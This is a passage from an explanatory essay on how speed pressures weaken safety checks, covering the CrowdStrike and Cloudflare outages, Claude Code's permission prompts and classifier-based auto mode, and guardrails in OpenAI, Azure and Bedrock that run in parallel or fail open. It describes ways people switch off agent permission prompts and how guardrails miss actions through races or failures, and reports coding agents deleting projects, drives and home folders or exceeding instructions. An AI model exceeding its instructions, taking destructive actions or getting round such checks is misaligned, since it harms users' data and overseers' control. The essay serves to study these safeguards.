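CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a feature whose definition listed 21 input fields, while the sensor code supplied only 20 values. The company had added the feature in February to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. Nobody noticed the mismatch because all the test files and the first four updates that used the feature had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value.

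One of the two new entries in the July update had a specific condition in that field. The validator was also written for 21 inputs, so it approved the entry. When the sensor tried to read the 21st value, it read past the end of the list and crashed Windows. As on Ariane 5, a simple test in the code would have prevented this, and CrowdStrike added one within a week. The Ariane engineers had left their test out to save processing time, but nothing suggests that CrowdStrike's engineers did the same.

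CrowdStrike says it was confident in the update because it had tested the feature in March, it trusted the validator, and the four earlier updates had worked. None of those four had used the 21st field, so their success was no evidence about that field.

The motive for leaving out staged release is less clear. CrowdStrike describes Rapid Response Content as a way to respond to new threats "at operational speed". Speed matters because customers remain exposed to a new attack until they receive the file that detects it. But the company did not say in either of its reviews that it rejected staged release because of the delay. It may never have seriously considered staged release for files that contained data and no program code.

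Suppose CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of machines, waited an hour, extended it to 10%, waited another hour, and then sent it to everyone. If the 8.5 million machines that crashed were spread evenly across the stages, about 85,000 would have crashed in the first hour. If CrowdStrike had still taken 78 minutes to withdraw the file, the second stage would have begun and the total would have reached about 850,000. Automatic monitoring could have stopped the update at the first stage, because machines began to crash soon after they received it. The drawback of this schedule is that 90% of customers would have received every good update two hours late.

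CrowdStrike has since adopted a similar schedule. New files go first to a small test group and then to progressively larger ones, with a wait after each step. The company also tests every new file; before, it stress-tested only the first one for each feature. Customers can now choose when and where they receive the files. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists the extra deployment stages as completed by 6 August, less than three weeks after the crash.

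### Cloudflare, 18 November and 5 December 2025

Cloudflare also treated software and configuration differently, and it had two large outages within 17 days. Its network sits between websites and their visitors, blocking attacks and speeding up page delivery. Cloudflare released new software first to its own employees and then to growing groups of customers, starting with those on free plans, and the system could reverse a bad release automatically. Configuration changes went through Quicksilver, a separate system that delivered them to 90% of Cloudflare's servers within seconds.

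The November outage began with a file that helps Cloudflare tell automated visitors from people. Cloudflare (2025) explains that it sent a new version to its whole network every few minutes because the operators of malicious bots change their tactics quickly. A change to database permissions caused duplicate entries in the file, which pushed it above a size limit in the software that read it. The software was not written to handle this, so it stopped with an error, and visitors saw error pages instead of websites. Significant failures lasted about two hours and ten minutes.

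The December outage started with a change that did go through a staged release. Cloudflare (2025) was gradually raising the size limit on the requests it inspects, to protect customers from a serious vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. Engineers then noticed that an internal tool for testing new security rules couldn't handle the larger size. Customers' traffic did not depend on this tool, so the engineers switched it off using the fast configuration system.

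That second change reached every server within seconds. It triggered a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years because nobody had used the off switch on that type of rule before. Websites that ran on an older part of the network and used a particular set of security rules returned errors for about 25 minutes. These sites accounted for 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handled.

Cloudflare's reports contain better evidence about speed than CrowdStrike's. In *Code Orange* (2025), the repair plan it published that December, Cloudflare writes of its configuration system that "the speed is a feature". Both changes were part of efforts to stay ahead of attackers, but the need for speed does not fully explain the December change. Protecting customers from the React vulnerability was urgent, yet that part of the work was already going out in stages. Switching off a test tool was much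 less urgent, but the engineers followed the standard procedure for the off switch, which used the fast system. Cloudflare does not report that anyone considered and rejected a slower route.

Cloudflare reached a similar conclusion about its whole configuration system. It said that sending a change everywhere almost instantly is often useful but "rarely necessary". The company had built one fast route for the few changes that needed it, and sent all the others through it too.

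### Whether Cloudflare finished the repairs

After the November outage, Cloudflare promised to release configuration changes in stages. It had not finished introducing this process when the December outage happened, and it believed the process would have helped limit the damage. It then paused other changes to its network and put the repairs ahead of all other work, aiming to finish them by the end of March 2026.

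The repairs themselves caused an outage on 20 February 2026. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that engineers wanted to automate the risky manual task of removing internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to announce. The new program asked a database for the addresses awaiting removal, but an error in the request made the database return every address. The program began deleting them one by one. An engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 address blocks, a quarter of those that customers had brought to Cloudflare. Restoring everything took until late that evening.

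Staged release for this system was still under development. The test data was not realistic enough to expose the error, and the tests covered what a customer would do but not what the program would do by itself. Tuber and Trumic do not blame haste, and the code was released two weeks after it was merged. The deletions happened gradually, which limited the damage, although nobody had designed this as a safeguard.

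On 1 May, about a month after its target date, Cloudflare announced in *Code Orange* (2026) that it had completed the work. A new tool, Snapstone, packages configuration changes, releases them in steps and reverses them if the network shows signs of trouble. It can handle both the kind of file that caused the November outage and the kind of switch that caused the one in December. Cloudflare says that "in most cases" its internal configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly, so some evidently still do. The announcement does not list these exceptions, and no outside body has published a test of the new system.

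The company's servers now also keep using the last working version when a bad file gets through. If there is no earlier version, each product fails open or fails closed, depending on what the engineers chose for it. The bot filter now fails open, which lets some unwanted bots through but keeps customers' websites available. That is probably the better choice for a service whose main job is to deliver web pages, though the owner of a website under attack by bots might prefer the opposite. Cloudflare had earlier suggested that customers of some services would be able to choose.

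The announcement also says that before Snapstone, teams could already release configuration in stages, but each team had to do a lot of work to set this up, so many did not. Skipping the stages was therefore easier as well as faster. Making staged release the default removes that incentive, much as a better setup mode on a lathe removes a reason to defeat the guard. To stop the old habits from returning, Cloudflare has written its lessons into mandatory engineering rules. AI reviewers compare every code change with the rules, and a person must also review any change that seems to break one.

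## Permission prompts switched off in coding agents

In August 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code's default so that an automatic check decided whether to allow each action, instead of the agent asking the user. This was nearly the opposite of Cloudflare's response to its outages, which was to make the slower, checked route the default. Claude Code users had been approving 97% of the permission prompts, and many had found ways to switch them off. Anthropic's figures are unusually detailed evidence of people removing an AI agent's checks, and interviews by independent researchers confirm that speed was one of the reasons. It is harder to tell whether the new default made the agent safer, because most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which benefits when its agent works for longer without stopping.

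### How the agent asks, and how to stop it asking

Suppose Claude Code is fixing a bug and needs to run the project's tests. In Manual mode, it pauses and shows the user the command with a one-line description. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can approve the command once, refuse it, or choose "Yes, and don't ask again". The last option saves an allow-rule that lets matching commands run without a prompt in every later session on that project. For file changes, this permission lasts only until the session ends. The agent can read project files and run simple commands, such as listing a folder, without asking.

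Users can also write rules by hand. An asterisk in a rule stands for any text, so a small change in wording can allow many more commands. The rule "git log *" allows only commands that display a project's history, but "git *" allows every Git command, including those that discard unsaved work. Under either rule, matching commands run without a prompt, while other commands still trigger one.

Bypass mode disables nearly all the prompts. Users start it with an option called "dangerously-skip-permissions". According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the first time they do this, they see a warning and are asked to accept responsibility for what the agent does. Once they accept, the warning doesn't appear in later sessions.

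Claude Code still shows a few prompts in bypass mode, including one before it deletes the user's whole home folder. If nobody answers within two minutes, it refuses to run the command. But Anthropic has since added a setting, with "EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY" in its name, that turns off this prompt too.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asks for permission less often because it runs most commands in a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses they can reach. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the actions that need approval, such as changing files outside the permitted folders or using a blocked network connection. Users who don't want to be asked can choose Full Access mode, which removes both the sandbox's limits and the prompts.

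### Why allowing Python allows everything

A command that begins with "python" can run any program written in the Python programming language, including one that deletes a folder, reads saved passwords, sends files to a stranger or starts other commands. Claude Code compares an allow-rule with the text of the command and does not examine what the program will do. A rule that allows "python" followed by anything therefore allows almost anything the user's own account can do.

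Coding agents write and run scripts constantly, so even a well-intentioned agent that misunderstands a task can easily put the mistake into a script. A separate rule that blocks "rm", the usual command for deleting files, would not help, because a short Python program can delete the same files without it. Even a rule that allows only one named script lets the agent run other code if it can edit that script.

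People who write such rules probably just want the agent to run their programs without stopping. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit at OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of internal users allowed every command beginning with "python". One person had permanently allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with no approvals.

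### What Claude Code users did with the prompts

Anthropic published its usage data when it announced the new default on 7 August 2026:

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | 97% |
| Plans that users rejected | 39% |
| Active command-line users who had written a shell allow-rule by hand, June 2026 | 49.5% |
| Users who had ever used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
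| Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | 25% |

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which described the design of Anthropic's automatic check, put the earlier approval rate at 93%. A high rate does not by itself show carelessness. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic therefore compares prompts with plans, the outlines that Claude Code can present before it starts work. Users reject plans 13 times as often, which suggests that they read what the agent shows them when it seems worth reading. However, people often reject a plan because they want to change part of it, and a plan contains much more to disagree with than a command that runs the tests.

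The data on allow-rules are stronger evidence, because writing a rule removes the prompt. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have a rule for Python or a similar tool. It is unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all users, about 48% had in effect allowed everything. If they are shares of those who had written a rule, the figure is about 24% of all users. The share with a handwritten rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, a pace that could not have continued for a full year.

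The 62% figure is harder to interpret because it combines people who gave up very little oversight, such as by once clicking "don't ask again" for a test command, with people in bypass mode, who gave up nearly all of it. The 25% figure measures disabling more directly, but it counts sessions, so a smaller group of heavy users could account for much of it. Some of those sessions presumably ran in the isolated environments that Anthropic recommends for bypass mode, though the announcement does not say what share did.

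People also seem to ask for fewer prompts as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users auto-approved all of the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), which summarizes similar data, reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them may have been watching the work and stepping in instead of approving actions in advance. That is still oversight, but it can come too late to stop an irreversible action.

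### One dangerous command among the harmless ones

To test whether people's approvals were a reliable safeguard, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work with the agent in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which was never run, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automatic check, a classifier model that assesses whether an action is safe and fits what the user asked for.

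Anthropic reports the totals and the number of disagreements, from which the rest of this table follows:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The totals give the catch rates used in the earlier example, 13.6% for the testers and 89% for the classifier. Together, they would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, so the testers would have added almost nothing to the classifier's protection.

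The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In a session with 200 prompts, three-quarters would come after the fiftieth. This decline is typical of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to a request they have already approved many times, as happened with the pop-up warnings at Citigroup. Part of the drop could have another cause, though. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous command at random, and testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

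With more than a thousand testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points. The artificial setting is a much bigger source of uncertainty. The testers had no files of their own to lose and did not know the project, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work and less able to notice an odd command. But they knew they were being evaluated, which often makes people more careful, and they had not spent months approving the same prompts under real deadlines. The catch rate at work could therefore be higher or lower. The experiment does show convincingly that competent people do not always read the prompts they are shown.

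The classifier's advantage is also less certain for real mistakes, which are often less obvious than a planted command. In an earlier Anthropic test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions.

A smaller independent experiment also found that people approve things they should refuse. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes 18 scripted actions by an AI assistant, some of which went beyond the task. One group approved or refused every action, another decided only on the ten actions that an automatic review passed on to them, and a third wrote rules in advance. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, summarise the results for the 113 participants. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far, and participants' own rules blocked fewer of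 them than either other method. When participants could choose a rule, they mostly chose "ask", which brought the prompts back.

### What developers say about their reasons

Anthropic's usage data record what people clicked but not why. The clearest evidence on motive comes from Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. One interviewee, who sometimes went straight to bypassing permissions, said that stopping to approve actions "kind of defeats the point of being faster". Another often approved requests without much thought because they were "in a rush to deliver something". A third said that, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, they decided not to read anything the agent produced.

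These people named speed as a reason themselves, which is rare in the cases described so far. They also gave other reasons. One had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests began to look alike. Several felt that individual approvals mattered less because they relied on a sandbox to contain any damage. Among the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 20.6% said they approved requests by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Another 22.4% refused to give blanket permission and preferred the agent to ask every time.

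Nearly half of the respondents (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, but in Anthropic's experiment fewer than one in seven testers noticed the dangerous command. Differences between the two groups may explain some of this gap, but people also tend to overestimate their own diligence.

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven kinds of action by coding agents. They found that 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Reviewing the code later cannot make up for this, because a command that deletes a database or leaks a password may leave no trace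 in the code.

Knowing about the danger did not seem to make developers more careful either. Of the developers who had heard of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it does not seem to arise only because heavy users both hear more stories and approve more requests. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more careless approval than others for six of the seven kinds of action.

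Neither survey used a random sample, and Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of their 583 responses, most of them because people had finished the questionnaire suspiciously fast. The percentages could be quite different for developers in general, but both surveys show that careless approval is common outside Anthropic's own data too.

Trębacz and colleagues say that frustration with Codex's permission prompts leads users to switch to Full Access mode, though they do not report how many do so. In their illustrative count of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and the other 720 would have needed a person's approval. At that rate, the agent would stop about 14 times in a session of 200 actions. A user at the screen who takes ten seconds to answer each prompt would spend less than two and a half minutes on them. But someone who starts a long task and leaves may return to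 find that the agent stopped after the first few minutes.

Sandboxing can remove many permission prompts without removing the protection. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%. But the sandbox has to be set up correctly, and it can interfere with legitimate work, which gives users a reason to switch it off.

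### Damage after automatic approval

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, or of flaws that would let them do so. The title refers to "YOLO mode" ("you only live once"), a common nickname for running an agent without prompts. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 products, including Claude Code (97 reports), Codex (61) and Cursor (37). In 158 of them, someone suffered confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrated a working attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing any damage.

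Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports. Zhong and colleagues explain that users accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. One Cursor user turned off a protection against deleting files so that the agent could remove duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Other agents in the collection wiped a whole drive or erased a home folder, sometimes because of an error as small as a misplaced quotation mark. Among the incidents and attacks with known outcomes, 40% caused damage that nobody could fully undo, such as the deletion of files the user had never backed up or the leak of a password.

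The 80 reports do not show how much automatic approval raises the risk. They make up 28% of the collection, and by mid-2026 a quarter of Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. If bypass mode was about as common across all 13 products, automatic approval would appear in roughly a quarter of reports even if it made no difference. But people are much more likely to post about a lost drive than a lost file, and nobody knows how many sessions the reports came from.

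Permission prompts would not have prevented all the damage. In 31 reports, a user approved a command without being able to tell what it would do. Zhong and colleagues show a Codex prompt that contained a long, dense line of shell code and included an option to turn off future prompts for a command that rewrites files. A prompt to run a short Python command can be just as uninformative, because it shows the script's name but not its contents.

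### The dispute over automatic approval by default

Anthropic released auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user, as an optional preview earlier in 2026. At the time, Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, and the company later extended it to its other plans. Users can still choose Manual mode.

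Anthropic's main defence of the change is that the old check had already weakened. The experiment, the allow-rules and the sessions in bypass mode all support this. Anthropic says that Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. Auto mode also ignores allow-rules as broad as the one for Python, so it restores a check for people who had written such rules.

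The change can also be seen as removing human review to increase output. Anthropic is open about this motive. In its preview announcement, it complained that with prompts "you can't kick off a large task and walk away", and in its August announcement it reported that auto mode users at business customers ship about 25% more code changes. That figure may partly reflect who adopts auto mode, since the busiest developers have the most to gain from it. It also does not measure the quality of the changes.

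In flagged sessions that Anthropic studied, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested was less common in auto mode, which runs without human approval, than in manually approved sessions. The data came from real sessions in May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting records from a live database, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. If human approval had been preventing serious harm, the auto mode sessions should have contained more of it.

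This result favours the view that the old check had decayed, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1% of the manual ones and 3% of the auto mode ones. Serious harm would then appear in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions, making auto mode slightly worse overall. Anthropic does not publish the share of sessions flagged in each mode. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

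The comparison doesn't support the fear that removing human approval leads to more serious harm, but it can't rule that out. It also can't show what happens to unusually careful reviewers, because it averages over everyone who approved actions by hand. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, quotes a member of the Claude Code team who likewise claims only that the main risks are far lower than with "the average human reviewer".

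The new default also did not automatically move the developers with the most to gain, those who had already made bypass mode their default, though Claude Code might ask them once whether they wanted to switch. It moved developers who had never changed the setting and so were still seeing prompts. Many of them had probably stopped reading the prompts or had written a broad allow-rule, and the classifier is very likely an improvement for them. The minority who still read prompts carefully lost a check that worked, unless they noticed the change and switched back to Manual mode. Anthropic showed a notice in the first affected session, which made the change more visible than a Python rule in a settings file. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

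## Guardrails that run alongside the agent or after it

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode checks an action before it runs. Many other guardrails start at the same time as the agent or inspect its output afterwards, so that users don't have to wait. These guardrails stay installed and keep producing results, but they can flag a harmful action, such as deleting a folder, too late to prevent it. Knight Capital's risk monitor had the same weakness because it showed positions only after the trades. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon all offer guardrails that run alongside or after the agent, and OpenAI's toolkit for building agents does this by default for checks on the user's request.

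### A race between the guardrail and the agent

OpenAI's Agents SDK is a toolkit developers use to build their own agents. One of its safeguards is the input guardrail, a function that examines the user's request and can end the run with an error. *Guardrails*, the manual for the JavaScript version, describes two modes. In parallel mode, the default, the guardrail and the agent start together. This minimises latency, but the agent may already have run tools when the guardrail rejects the request. In blocking mode, the agent starts only after the guardrail has finished. The Python guide, also called *Guardrails*, gives the same default.

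Suppose someone asks an agent to delete a folder that the developer meant to protect. The guardrail takes 600 milliseconds to reject the request, the agent's model takes 400 milliseconds to call the delete tool, and the tool takes 50:

| Time | Parallel mode | Blocking mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Guardrail and agent start | Guardrail starts |
| 400 ms | Agent calls the delete tool | Guardrail still running |
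| 450 ms | The folder is gone | Guardrail still running |
| 600 ms | Guardrail rejects the request and the run ends | Guardrail rejects the request and the agent never starts |

In parallel mode, the correct verdict comes 150 milliseconds too late. Blocking mode saves the folder but delays every harmless request by 600 milliseconds. This delay occurs only once per request, however many tool calls follow, because an input guardrail does not run again before each call. A developer could also let the model start immediately and hold back only the tool call, which would cut the wait to 200 milliseconds.

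Liu and colleagues reported a median of 5.3 seconds for a model call in GitHub Copilot, so a 600-millisecond guardrail running in parallel would normally finish well before a coding agent's first tool call. But the guardrail in OpenAI's sample code is a second agent, and if its model is as slow as the main agent's, either could finish first. Parallel mode is therefore riskiest when the guardrail is slow, which is also when developers have the strongest reason to use it.

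The SDK also has tool guardrails, which avoid the race by checking each call before the tool runs. They cover only tools that the developer has written as functions, not the built-in tools for running shell commands, applying changes to files or controlling a computer, which can do some of the worst damage. For actions such as edits and shell commands, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends pausing for a person's approval. It also warns that input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, not for any agent that later takes over the work.

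### The user reports about parallel mode

Users noticed the problem soon after OpenAI released the SDK. In the SDK's GitHub repository, rach (2025) proposed in *Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete* that the agent wait for the guardrails to finish. The example was an agent with access to files and a guardrail meant to forbid deleting them. Because the two started together, the agent might delete a file anyway.

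An OpenAI maintainer closed the proposal three days later, saying that the behaviour was intended and that developers could run their own check before starting the agent. When rach asked why, the maintainer answered "for latency" and explained that if the request passes the guardrail, the agent has already made progress. This is unusually direct evidence of the motive for the original design, but nothing in the exchange suggests that OpenAI had removed an earlier version that waited for the guardrail.

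*Input guardrail tripwire allows tool execution to continue after exception is raised*, a later report by adeelmc, described a guardrail that correctly rejected a request. The run should have stopped there, but OpenAI's logs showed tools still running after the error. Even cancelling a run immediately can prevent only the next step, not recall a request that a tool has already sent to an outside service.

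Complaints like these probably led to blocking mode, which was added in the 0.5 series of the Python version. RVV-karma, a contributor who wrote documentation for it, listed among its uses preventing race conditions, which are errors that depend on which of two processes finishes first. Blocking mode does what rach had asked for, but developers have to turn it on. The sample code in the JavaScript manual turns it on, but the Python sample doesn't, so developers who copy the Python sample get a guardrail that runs in parallel with the agent.

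### Text that users see before the filter has checked it

Chatbots usually stream an answer, showing it piece by piece as the model writes it. Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models, filters that text for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. By default, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, the service holds back each chunk of text until the filter has passed it. With the optional asynchronous filter, the service sends the text immediately and checks it afterward. If the filter finds a violation, it stops the stream, and Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters (roughly 170 English words) of the offending text. In Microsoft's sample response to a request for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", nearly 1,000 characters had gone out when the filter stopped the answer.

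Microsoft tells customers that the faster, asynchronous filter is less safe than the default and that users could see harmful text the default would have blocked. It recommends the default for uses such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous filter for internal development tools or creative writing assistants. Developers who choose the asynchronous filter should be ready to remove text from the screen if the filter flags it after it appears. They may also lose the protection of Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment for that text.

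Microsoft dropped the approval requirement for the faster mode within six months. *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service* (Zarfati, 2023) introduced the mode in November 2023 for approved customers only, "to ensure responsible use". *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service* lists it as available to all Azure OpenAI customers in May 2024. The entry mentions improved latency but gives no reason for the change. Customers still need Microsoft's approval to switch the filters off completely, so delaying the check is easier than disabling it.

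*Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, cites users' reports that switching to the asynchronous filter helps when text arrives slowly and in big chunks. Developers who learn about the filter this way may well think of it as a performance setting.

A late signal is more useful for text that people read than for commands that a program runs. A shell command that deletes a folder can be shorter than 20 characters, so a filter running up to 1,000 characters behind could not prevent the deletion. A developer who used the same arrangement to check an agent's commands would have this problem, though Microsoft did not design these filters to catch dangerous commands.

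Amazon Bedrock, a competing cloud service, offers a similar choice. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode that scans each chunk before the user sees it and an asynchronous mode that scans in the background but cannot mask sensitive information. OpenAI Guardrails, a library separate from the Agents SDK, adds configurable checks to model calls. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* labels the library's default "safe" and its streaming option "fast".

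| Product and check | Default | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, user's request | Runs while the agent works | Finishes before the agent starts |
| OpenAI Guardrails, model's answer | Finishes before the user sees anything | Runs while the answer streams |
| Azure OpenAI, streamed answer | Passes each chunk before release | Runs after release |
| Amazon Bedrock, streamed answer | Passes each chunk before release | Runs after release |

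The three products that check a model's answer wait for the check by default. The Agents SDK is the only product in the table that lets the system proceed without waiting by default, and the only one whose check is meant to stop an agent that can change files or cancel orders.

Checking output in small chunks can also reduce throughput. Bedrock's agents check their output every 50 characters unless the developer sets a larger interval, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026). *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* describes a team of 15 developers using Claude Code through Bedrock with the same interval. Each function they generate is about 5,000 characters long and needs 100 checks, so 15 functions at once need 1,500, and Bedrock begins to refuse requests. An interval of 1,000 characters would cut this to five checks per function.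 The guardrail would still scan all the text, but users would see it in larger pieces.

There seems to be no published survey of how many deployments use each mode. The documentation covers what the companies offer and recommend, but not what their customers chose. Many developers probably keep the defaults, which would mean most streamed text gets checked in time and most input guardrails in the Agents SDK run in parallel, but this is only a guess.

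### When the guardrail cannot run

A guardrail can also miss a harmful action because it fails to run. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Quickstart* for the OpenAI Guardrails library stated that, by default, a guardrail that fails to run counts as not triggered and the request goes ahead. The page gives the example of an invalid model name. If a developer misspelled the name of the checking model, the guardrail would fail on every request and return the same "not triggered" result as it does for harmless ones.

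OpenAI calls this default "fail-safe", although it is fail-open. The library also has a strict mode that raises an error when a guardrail cannot run, but developers have to select it.

Azure's filter fails open too. If it is down or cannot finish in time, the customer receives unfiltered text with the normal success code and an error message in the response saying that the contents "are not filtered". Microsoft's *Content filtering* advises developers to check for that message. An application that ignores it will work normally, and if heavy traffic slows the filter, more text may go through unchecked without anyone having decided to allow it.

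Other products fail closed, which means they stop the request if the check fails. API7's gateway, a program that passes requests between applications and AI models, blocks a request by default if Amazon's guardrail fails or times out, according to the company's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails*. A research guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) also fails closed on errors, timeouts and malformed verdicts, and any block ends the agent's whole run. OpenAI itself recommends failing closed for agents that do authorised cybersecurity work.

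Developers have a practical reason to prefer fail-open. Suppose a guardrail fails to respond to one call in a thousand, and an agent makes 200 tool calls in a session. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. If every failure ends the run, the guardrail will interrupt that share of sessions for no good reason. With fail-open, nobody notices the failures, and one action in a thousand runs unchecked. That may be tolerable if the failures are random, but it is much less so if they cluster on long, complicated tasks, where checks take longest and are most likely to time out.

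### How long guardrails take

The delays given earlier ranged from under a millisecond to many seconds, and recent tests of other guards show a similar range. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes one of the faster guards, a model that reads the request and outputs a single token, allow or block. *AgentRedBench* (2026) presents another, a classifier small enough to run on an ordinary processor, which scans tool output before the agent reads it.

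Slower designs call a large model, sometimes repeatedly. *ToolFence* (2026) describes a guard that immediately allows calls that match a plan and uses a model to check only the others. Its tests also included CaMeL, an earlier defence that repeatedly has a model write restricted code for the task. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) presents TRIAD, which can make the agent revise a risky plan several times. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compares guards for agents that control simulated robots, from plain rules (AgentSpec) to a design that reasons about every small movement (RoboSafe).

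| Guard | Added delay | Measured per | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | practically zero | robot task | *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* |
| Single-token model | 19 to 25 ms (median) | model call | *Persona Guardrail* |
| Small classifier | 39 ms (median) | tool response | *AgentRedBench* |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.15 s | agent step | *SAFETY SENTRY* |
| ToolFence | 4.0 s | whole task | *ToolFence* |
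| TRIAD | 5.1 s on average, 24.2 s at most | agent step | *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* |
| RoboSafe | 22.8 s | robot task | *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* |
| CaMeL | 75.4 s | whole task | *ToolFence* |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the researchers used different hardware and tasks, and the single-token figure leaves out network delay. But these differences are far too small to explain the range. In the ToolFence tests, tasks took 6.3 seconds without any defence and about 13 times as long with CaMeL.

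When a guard is fast, developers gain little by letting the agent run ahead of it. Even the 0.6-second guard in *StepGuard* took only 7.24% of total task time when it inspected every tool call, about four per task. But a fast guard may give less useful verdicts. Llama Guard 3 outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", while the slower guard tested beside it in *SAFETY SENTRY* also gives a reason and can prompt the user with a question.

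Running a safety check during the work, rather than before it, sometimes reduces safety only slightly. *Asynchronous Reasoning* (2025) tested a language model on harmful requests, with instructions to consider safety before answering. When the model finished reasoning before it began to answer, no attack succeeded. When it reasoned and answered at the same time, 0.5% of attacks succeeded, and the median delay fell by 23% or 31%, depending on the measure. That experiment covered one model writing text. For agents that act, *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) warns that a harmful action may go out before slower monitoring can intervene.

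### Checking only some actions

Another way to limit the delay is to run a slow check less often. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a guard that reviews the agent's whole run once, just before the agent delivers its final response. A single review keeps delay and cost low and can stop a harmful answer from reaching the user, but by then the agent has already run its commands.

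*Agent-Sentry* (2026) instead describes quick rules that check every action and send only the doubtful ones to a language model, which takes 1.2 seconds per action. In tests, 3.1% of actions went to the model. This cut the delay for an average run of two actions from 2.4 seconds to 0.073 seconds. However, a harmful action that the rules wrongly clear never reaches the model.

Random sampling is less worthwhile when harm is irreversible. In the earlier example of a half-second guardrail, checking every command cost 1.2 cents per command and prevented 89 cents of expected loss. Checking one command in ten at random would cost 0.12 cents per command on average and prevent 8.9 cents of loss, saving the developer about a cent but losing 80 cents of protection. Sampling reduces costs and benefits in the same proportion, so if the check is worth running on one such command, it is worth running on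 all of them.

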